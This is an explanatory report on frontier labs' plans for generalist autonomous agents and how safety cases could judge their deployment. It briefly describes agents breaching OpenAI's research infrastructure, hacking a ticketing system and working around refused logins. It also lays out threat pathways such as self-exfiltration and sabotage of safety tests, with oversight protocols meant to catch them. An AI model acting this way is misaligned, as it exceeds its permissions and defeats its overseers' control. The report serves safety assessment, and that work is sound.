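# Generalist autonomous AI agents: what frontier labs aim to build and how to judge whether it is safe to deploy

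## What the labs say they are building

A generalist AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards goals across most kinds of task people do. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, whereas an agent told to find out why a shop's sales fell in March, for example, plans the steps, opens the files and programs it needs, checks the results and carries on until it has an answer. Four large American companies have published plans for such systems: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory develops the Gemini models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Meta, which owns Facebook.

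*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the labs' aim as building systems that plan, act and pursue goals on their own, across almost every task a human can do. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors are critics who want the companies to build something else, so their summary is worth checking against what the companies have published. However, their account of what an agent is does not depend on their conclusions.

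### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Its degree of agency depends on its intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness.

Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. Affordances are the things a system can act on, such as files, accounts, money, networks and other agents. The authors' example of high intelligence with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost wholly paralysed. An AI system with only a chat window still has a few affordances, because its answers can influence the people who read them. Internet access adds many more. The authors suggest that limiting a system to the internet is not a tight restriction, because the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

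Goal-directedness is the tendency to favour one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves that lead to winning over losing, but a program that only estimates how likely each label is for a photograph is not. Bengio and colleagues say that a raw language model, which learns only to predict how human-written text continues, is not goal-directed either. Developers add goal-directedness in later training, when they reward the answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, a user can get much the same effect by writing a goal into the model's instructions and turning its outputs into actions.

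The authors claim that an AI system needs all three ingredients before people could lose control of it, and that removing any one would remove most of that danger. This claim does not cover misuse. They concede that their own proposed design, which has no goals of its own, can still help a user who has bad ones.

Goals also introduce the problem of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach to safety, gives the example of an AI system that is asked for cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already occupy. The system pursues the user's aim by means the user did not intend. This requires no malice or even unusual intelligence, only a goal, some affordances and an instruction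 that leaves out what any person would take for granted.

### Why generality and autonomy are separate scales

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, but public discussion tends to treat them as the same thing because the companies want both at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate each on a separate scale from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

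| Level | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; a person directly oversees everything else | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; a person stays engaged, ready to take over | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks independently; needs a person's input for critical decisions | Works across domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic |
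| 4 | Does all tasks independently in certain circumstances; a person keeps oversight outside them | Works across most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Can do every mental task that humans do |

A medical program that reads one kind of scan and passes its finding to a doctor is low on both autonomy and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless taxi high on autonomy and low on generality, at 4 and 2, because it handles traffic without a driver but can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, is low on autonomy and high on generality, at 2 and 3. It could translate, advise and write code, but a person had to start every task and check every result. A generalist agent is high on both scales. The closest system in the 2025 ratings was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools, at 3 and 3. Anthropic has since replaced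 that model with much stronger ones.

These ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, not measurements. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, gets a 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude with tools, because the scale rates only how independently a system does whatever it does. It doesn't measure how much damage the system could do, which depends on its affordances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on what its developers connect it to, so an assessment of the model alone is of limited use.

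Autonomy and generality raise different problems for anyone judging safety, because a more autonomous agent gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake and a more general one faces more situations that nobody thought to test. Kasirzadeh and Google DeepMind's Gabriel argue that Level 5, the top of the autonomy scale, is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its alignment is robust and its capabilities are significantly limited. A generalist agent with internet access would fail at least the first condition.

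### The stated goals

OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly describe the systems they aim to build as autonomous. Google does so in its research writing but implies it in its product plans, and Meta mostly implies it.

OpenAI's commitment is the oldest. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it exists to bring about safely, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers both autonomy and generality, and measures generality by paid work. OpenAI has also used a looser definition. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy. A machine that only answered questions could meet the second definition but not the first.

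In autumn 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented a timetable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the company was aiming for a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, and for a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run research projects independently, by March 2028. The company's June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), set out three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". It softened the 2028 target to an "internal belief" that AI systems might by then be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, in tandem with its human staff. By September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the planned researcher as one that would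 work "under human supervision". It also reported that the company, by its own measurements, had reached the intern goal on time.

In under a year, the description changed from "fully autonomous" to "in tandem" and then to "under human supervision". Some of the shift may come from the reporting, since "fully autonomous" is The Decoder's paraphrase, not a quotation from Pachocki. The shift still matters because an automated researcher that works under supervision and one that runs its own projects are at different levels of the autonomy scale, and a developer would need different evidence for each.

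The June plan contains a stronger qualification. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," Altman and Pachocki wrote, adding that such a future would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In their account, people keep the long-term role of deciding what is worth doing. This is consistent with the Charter if OpenAI means to automate the work and leave the choices to people. But much of research consists of making choices. In September the company reported that its staff still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and a true AI researcher would take over at least some of those decisions. OpenAI has not specified which ones would remain with people. Its vocabulary has also shifted, which adds to the uncertainty. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean the freedom that OpenAI's users should have, and the goal he states is to put "truly general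 AI" in as many hands as possible.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent, and the most detailed of the four, is a definition of "powerful AI" by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition from his earlier writing. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have every interface available to a person who works remotely, including keyboard, video and the open internet, and could operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. People could give it tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, which it would carry out autonomously "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification where necessary. The computing resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could be one or two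 years away, or considerably further off.

Amodei offers that list as a description of the level of AI that worries him, not as a product plan. The first worry he lists is "autonomy risks", meaning that the systems might have aims hostile to people. But he also runs Anthropic, which is building towards that level, and he says its models are already speeding up work on their successors. He compares "powerful AI" to a smart employee, who works alone for long stretches and asks before important decisions. That puts it somewhere around level 3 or 4 for autonomy, well short of a system that works without human oversight.

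Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* (2025) describes an assistant that understands a user's situation and can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". It does not use the word "autonomous", though an assistant that acts on someone's behalf must take at least some steps without that person. Dragan and colleagues at Google are more direct. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and expect that with agentic abilities it could plan and carry out actions autonomously. Google now sells an early version of the assistant, Gemini Spark, which it introduced in *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026). Spark works in the background across a user's email and documents, even when the phone is locked. Users choose which apps it can reach, and Google designed it to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or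 sending emails.

Meta presents itself as the exception. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone their own superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct the technology centrally towards "automating all valuable work". Meta's longer statement of August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, has the slogan "Invention, not automation" and describes an agent that works around the clock on its owner's health, career, finances and home. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts this domestic emphasis with the office work that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly pursued. The difference matters less for safety than the marketing suggests, because an agent that monitors its owner's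 sleep, orders the groceries and helps to manage the money needs sensors, private records and a means of payment. These are as wide a set of affordances as most office jobs require.

Zuckerberg differs from the other companies on two further points. First, he defines alignment as agents sharing "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety boundaries. A system is ordinarily called misaligned if it does what neither its developer nor its user intended, which leaves open what should happen when the two want different things. Zuckerberg mostly sides with the user, so a great deal depends on the boundaries, which he mentions only in passing. The second point concerns recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve themselves or build their successors. He argues that people should direct the large majority of the world's AI, but that letting a system direct its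 own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" so long as the overall balance of power favours people. Altman and Pachocki wrote two months earlier that AI should not become untethered from people's goals. It is hard to see how the same design could follow both positions.

### The reasons they give

Labs have clear commercial reasons to build agents. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) told Google's developer conference that people now want to see value in the products they use every day, and he presented agents as the way to provide it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, and that Altman expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to sustain the company's plans. Bengio and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars, which is a figure for the technology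 as a whole, not for any one company's earnings. They also list rivalry between states as a pressure. Zuckerberg makes a similar point about competition, writing that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable".

The scientific case for agents is older than the current products. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* (2024) that AGI requires systems that can reason, break problems down and carry out actions. He said the laboratory had worked towards agents since its early programs for chess and Go. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (May 2026), he called the coming year of agents "a practice run" for AGI, which he expected around 2030 and possibly in 2029. All four companies also say agents could speed up discovery, especially in medicine. Bengio and colleagues dispute that science needs agents.

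A further reason for OpenAI is that automated researchers could help with alignment itself. Altman and Pachocki think alignment is a hard research problem and that their staff will need AI systems to work on it with them. This may well be right, but it would put the company in the awkward position of relying on agents to help make agents safe. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

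Most of these reasons support building capable agents, but few support removing human supervision. Hassabis, for instance, argues that a general system must be able to act, but this doesn't settle how often a person should check what it does. The main reason to make agents more autonomous is to save human time, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a developer gets this saving only by making oversight weaker or less frequent.

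A developer that wants to make that trade has to justify it, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer needs to make this case before deployment because an agent can send messages, move money or change code before anyone reviews it, and some of those actions can't be undone. Starting with a small trial doesn't remove the difficulty because, as Amodei warns, faults that arise in training may not appear in testing or small-scale use. For an automated researcher, the case is needed even earlier, because the company that builds it is also the first to use it.

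## Describe what the agent will do and what it can reach

A safety case starts with a system description, an account of the agent and the setting it will work in. Every later claim depends on it. To argue that the agent couldn't steal money, for example, a developer has to know whether it can log in to a bank account. Arguing that staff would catch a mistake requires knowing how long the agent works before anyone checks. The description has to cover both the model and everything the developer connects it to.

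An agent is harder to describe than an ordinary program, whose code fixes what it will do. The agent's later actions depend on what it finds earlier, so nobody can list them in advance. The developer can still describe the cycle in which the agent works and the limits on what it can reach.

### One long task from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from training data would produce a better model. The experiment might take a skilled person two days. The researcher gives an agent the question, access to the data and a budget of computing time.

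The agent begins with a plan: make a cleaned copy of the data, train one small model on each version, compare the two models on the same tests and write up the result. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so to carry out the first step it writes a command. The software around it runs the command and returns the output, such as a count of the documents removed or an error message. The model reads this output and chooses the next action. The loop may repeat hundreds of times before the experiment is finished. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, calls the record of this loop a "state-action-observation trajectory". It shows the situation at each step, what the agent did and what came back, and anyone reviewing the work afterwards would need to read it.

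Training the two models takes all night. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a two-day job produces more than fits. So the agent keeps notes in files on which version of the data it used, which run crashed and what is left to do. Zhang and colleagues call the lasting environment of files, browsers and logs a "workspace". They use "skill" for a reusable procedure, such as how to start a training run on the company's machines and what to check afterwards. Notes and skills let an agent work for days, but they also preserve its mistakes. If the agent records the wrong folder as the cleaned data, later steps will use the wrong data.

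While the models train, the agent hands some of the work to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and instructs. One writes the tests and another watches the training runs. The researcher may never read the agent's instructions to them. When a run crashes, the agent reads the log, fixes the faulty line of code and restarts the run. In the morning it compares the scores and writes its report.

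The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a real case, described by Anthropic, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The point at which an agent stops to ask is a design choice, and the system description should state it.

OpenAI's September 2026 report uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In the example above, the researcher did the deciding and the agent did almost everything else. OpenAI's records show a similar division. Between January and August, its researchers used agents more in every category of work it tracked, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

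### The inventory

From a walk-through like this one, the developer can draw up an inventory. The right-hand column fills it in for the imaginary research agent.

| Entry | What the developer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The work the agent should do, and any work it must not do | Data experiments on small models; no changes to models on sale |
| Affordances | Everything it can act on | Training data, code, processors, staff chat, subagents |
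| Permissions | What it may do alone and what needs approval | May start runs within budget; must ask before deleting data |
| Unsupervised work | The longest stretch between human checks, in hours and in actions | One night, up to 500 actions |
| Copies | How many run at once, and whether they can communicate | Up to 500, with shared files |
| Users | The developer's own staff, selected customers or the public | Research staff only |

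Affordances and permissions need separate entries because forbidding an action doesn't make it impossible. If the developer tells the agent not to delete data but gives it an account that can, deletion should be listed as an affordance. Affordances also include resources that don't look like tools, such as computing power. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing resources that Google uses to develop its next Gemini models. Computing power matters for safety much as money does, because an agent could use it to run more agents.

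An inventory based on account settings lists only the access the developer meant to give an agent, so someone also has to test whether the agent can get past those limits. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with significant additional restrictions. A list of the agents' access based on the old settings would have been wrong.

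The inventory also has to cover other models that the work could move to. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing time allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving some of their work to models that the new rules did not cover. A safety case for Astra alone would have left out any work that moved.

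Developers often describe unsupervised work too loosely. "Human oversight" could mean that a person approves each action or that someone reads a summary once a week. *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of an AI system that held oral examinations for 247 students, is a good model because it states exactly where people were involved and what they saw. No staff were in the examination room, and nobody reviewed or adjusted a grade before the system recorded it. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the student's code and then decided. This arrangement was tolerable because a teaching assistant could correct a grade later, but it would be much riskier for an agent that pays invoices.

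The number of copies matters because small risks add up. Suppose one action in 10,000 does real damage. A single agent taking 200 actions a day would cause an incident about once every 50 days, but 500 such agents would cause about ten a day. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In the examination study, 13 of the 23 appeals students filed arose from one recurring error.

The last entry, on users, affects all the others. A public release exposes an agent to requests the developer did not foresee and to people who want to misuse it. Internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work, avoids most of that exposure, but it may give the agent access that no customer would get, such as to unreleased models and the systems that train them. An agent that is both released publicly and used internally therefore needs a separate inventory for each use.

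### How far agents now go

A developer also has to record how much work the agent does and how much people still do. OpenAI, which has published some of the most detailed figures, reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the count includes subagents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work.

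The figure measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, so six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a discovery. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) presented it as more than three days of "research output" per human day. The Rundown AI reports that the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October. Use also varied widely among researchers. In August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

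Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting these as successes without mentioning the interventions would make the agents look more autonomous than they were.

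OpenAI's November figures, summarised by The Rundown AI, count only the tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed this way rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed during those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by kind of work. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. An inventory that lists "research" as a single task would not show this difference.

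Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. That estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The companies' percentages can't be compared directly, because OpenAI counts tasks that its staff chose to delegate, Google counts code changes, and Anthropic weights work by the hours it would take a person. But all three are consistent with agents doing a lot of work while a person stays involved, at around level 2 or 3 on the autonomy scale.

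The usual measure for comparing models is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR published new results in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take people about a working week. That is roughly eight times as long, but the comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

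The time horizon doesn't show how long anyone can safely leave an agent alone. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon, and the horizon measures how long tasks take people, which may be very different from how long they take the agent. Most of the progress has also come on work that a computer can check. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that bear on AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

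There is less evidence about paid work outside software, and much of it covers how people use agents rather than the results. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 80.6% of users had made a request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% had made one for more than an hour. Requests for more than eight hours of work grew fastest, from a low base. These figures include coding, and they don't measure how many users got what they asked for. The examination study is narrower but closer to a measure of finished work. A human examiner would have needed about 146 hours for the same sittings, while the AI system needed about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time over the semester, plus two to three hours per exercise to review the topics. The system saved time on work that universities pay people to do, but this was a single well-defined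 job with a route for appeals, and it provides little evidence about how an agent would handle a company's purchasing or legal work.

### Reliability is a separate measurement

An agent that can do a hard task may still fail at an easy one. Safety depends heavily on the easy tasks because a long job contains so many of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked the models each question several times.

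The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every try and every variant in a group. Each could answer the questions correctly at least once in four tries, but not consistently. For the weakest model, the gap between what it could do and what it did every time was 80.1 percentage points.

These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. The exam also doesn't test agents directly, since it consists of single questions without tools. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. An agent that works from pictures of a screen may therefore misread a figure that a text-based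 agent would have received correctly.

Small error rates become serious over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. To finish 100 steps nine times out of ten, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. In ITPro's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says AI isn't a 'silver bullet'*, Hassabis likewise compared a 1% error rate to compound interest. He was discussing AI models that simulate the physical world, but the arithmetic is the same for an agent.

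Real agents can do better than this because many errors can be repaired. In the research example, the agent repaired a training run that had crashed. If an agent notices and repairs half its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and it can work for twice as long with the same chance of success.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
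|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| Half | 78% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 90% |

Agents' ability to fix their own mistakes probably explains much of the recent progress on long tasks. If a week-long task takes 1,000 actions, an agent that never fixed a mistake would need a 99.93% chance of getting each action right to finish the task half the time. It seems more likely that current agents make many mistakes and fix most of them. Zhang and colleagues write that a single failed command could derail early agents, and they attribute the improvement partly to workspaces where an agent can monitor its progress and verify the final result.

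The table does not show the limits of repair. To repair a mistake, an agent needs some sign that a step went wrong. A crashed program gives one, but a badly chosen comparison between two models may not. If the agent misunderstood the request, it will check its work against the same misunderstanding. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, can't be undone even if the agent notices them. The permissions entry in the inventory should therefore mark which actions are irreversible, and a developer should measure the success rate on those actions separately.

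Persistence can also cause problems, because an agent that is good at getting past failed steps may treat a refused login as one of them and look for another way in. The developer should therefore record how the agent responds to limits, as well as how often it completes the task.

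## Set the acceptable risk and lay out the argument

After describing an agent, a developer has to state how much risk is acceptable and argue that the agent stays within that limit. Companies in other dangerous industries have done this for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

Safety regulation in energy and transport traditionally consisted of design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in those rules, because a company could follow them without examining the safety of its plant as a whole. When a company submits a safety case, reviewers treat its system as unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must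 approve the case before granting a licence to build or operate. Aviation also uses safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had one drawn in a standard flow-chart notation.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define "safe enough", usually as a limit on the chance of a given harm. The *evidence* is observable facts, such as test results and expert judgements. The *arguments* explain why that evidence is enough to show the system meets the objectives. The *scope* sets the conditions under which the conclusion holds, including who can use the system, which protections are running and when the case expires. For an agent, most of the scope comes from the inventory of its tasks, affordances and permissions.

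The objectives have to be about outcomes rather than effort, because an agent may still be dangerous after its developer has run the best available tests.

### Choosing the limit

Aviation and nuclear regulators express the limit as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from each. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

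There is no agreed figure for acceptable risk from AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period of a deployment, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. For a year-long deployment, the 0.1% limit is 10,000 times looser. Both figures are only illustrations, but a developer could meet the looser limit and miss the stricter one by a wide margin.

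Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, where international guidance combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity. But Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely harmful, even a negligible chance of it outweighs any benefit. They suggest using the "reasonably practicable" test to avoid this problem. In the nuclear scheme, however, that test applies only below the unacceptable level of risk, so someone still has to set that level. The test also leaves much of the judgement to the company that would profit from deployment, while other people bear most of the risk.

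A developer should also set a yearly limit on severe failures and work out from it how much risk each task may carry. A limit set only per task allows total harm to grow with use, and an agent's use can multiply within months. An agent that fails severely once in a million tasks would cause 100 severe failures a year if it did 100 million tasks a year. To keep severe failures to one in ten years at that volume, the limit would have to be one in a billion tasks.

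AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs stronger protections. Capabilities are easier to test than probabilities, but Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows only that a harm is possible. Its likelihood also depends on who has access, what they want and what obstacles they face.

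Some developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, then after ten releases the risk could be about 2.6 times that of the original model, even though every release passed.

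### Four families of argument

After setting a limit, the developer needs reasons to believe the agent meets it. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible reasons into four groups, using the analogy of a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Family | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | Corresponding argument for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | Inability argument |
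| Control | The robber is in jail | Oversight argument, or safeguards where the threat is a user or attacker |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | Alignment argument |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | Testimony from another AI system |

An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if someone removed all the restrictions on the model. Developers can't safely ask a model to build a weapon, so they give it harmless tasks that it would need to master first. They also train it to do those tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal. If it still fails, they infer that it could not do the dangerous task either.

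In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable of the harm and relies on restrictions to prevent it. Clymer and colleagues cautiously assume that some models and users will pursue the best strategy available to them, so testers must show that this strategy fails. Control arguments include oversight, which means monitoring an agent's work and stopping it in time, and safeguards, such as blocking a malicious customer. Removing an affordance, such as internet access, can support both.

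In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even where it could do harm. This requires evidence that its good behaviour in tests will continue in use. In a deference argument, the developer leaves the safety judgement to an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as reliable as a human expert's. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought AI systems fell far short of that standard. The developer must also first argue that the adviser is aligned, because the adviser has to be honest.

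They expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference as models improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence for weak models, but doubted that the approach would work for systems able to automate half of all mental work, because such systems would probably have some of those capabilities. This is a problem for anyone building a generalist agent, because the labs' stated goal is a system for which the best-established argument no longer works. Buhl and colleagues agreed in 2024 that arguments based on control, trustworthiness and deference lacked well-established methods.

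### A skeleton case for one agent

The imaginary research agent from the inventory, which runs experiments for a company's own staff, shows how the parts of the argument fit together. The pathways below are only examples.

| Pathway to severe harm | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets up copies of itself outside the company | It couldn't keep them running, even with free access to the internet (inability) | Failed attempts in simulations by versions trained for the purpose |
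| The agent tampers with the safety tests of the next model | It would not try (alignment), and reviewers would catch it if it did (oversight) | Its behaviour across varied tasks; exercises in which reviewers look for planted sabotage |
| An intruder with a stolen staff account turns the agent on outside targets | The safeguards would block the intruder | Attack exercises by outside specialists |
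| A pathway that nobody has listed | Any such pathway is unlikely enough to fit within the limit | An independent search for hazards; records of incidents and near misses |

The four rows support the top claim that, for six months and within the limits of the inventory, the chance that this agent causes a catastrophe is below the agreed figure. The top claim holds only if every row does. If the limit is one in 100,000, the four rows have to share it, and a weak argument in one row uses up the risk allowed for the others. Within the second row, either argument could be enough on its own if it were strong. Engineers usually draw this structure as a chart in which each claim branches into the claims and evidence beneath it, so a reviewer can see what else fails when one piece of evidence does.

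The last row is the hardest to support because no test can directly show that a list of hazards is complete. The developer has to rely on how thoroughly different people have searched for hazards.

The case also has to cover the copies working together. Clymer and colleagues suggest assessing each part of a large system separately, then looking for harms that take several parts to cause. For example, one copy of the research agent might write a faulty code change and another might approve it, although neither could have put the change into use alone.

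Finally, the case needs an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues' sample case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the system changes more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

### Why one use does not cover the next

Suppose the same company connects the same model to its purchasing system. The agent can now pay suppliers and read messages from strangers, which might contain instructions meant to mislead it. The evidence about planted sabotage in research code shows little about false invoices. The affordances, the pathways and the people checking the work have all changed, so the safety case for research doesn't support the new use.

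A developer could write a second case for purchasing. But it can't write one for every task once a generalist agent is on public sale, because customers choose the tasks. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a system with such open-ended uses. They suggest that developers may have to limit their cases to specific applications, although developers have a commercial interest in a wider scope. Alternatively, a developer could make a claim that holds for any task. If a person approves every payment above a small sum, for example, that protection applies equally to an agent that buys chemicals and one that books hotels.

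Risks from separate uses also add up. Twenty uses that each carry a one-in-10-million yearly chance of catastrophe together carry a yearly chance of about one in 500,000. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety policies tend to judge each risk separately and often don't say how to combine them. For a general system, leaving this out could matter more than imprecision in any single estimate.

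### How many clean tests a developer would need

To show by testing alone that severe failures happen in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need to run the agent about three million times without a severe failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, *n* such trials rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, the developer needs roughly 3/*p* trials. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3/*n*.

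| Claimed limit on severe failures | Clean trials needed | Failures per year at that limit, with 100 million tasks |
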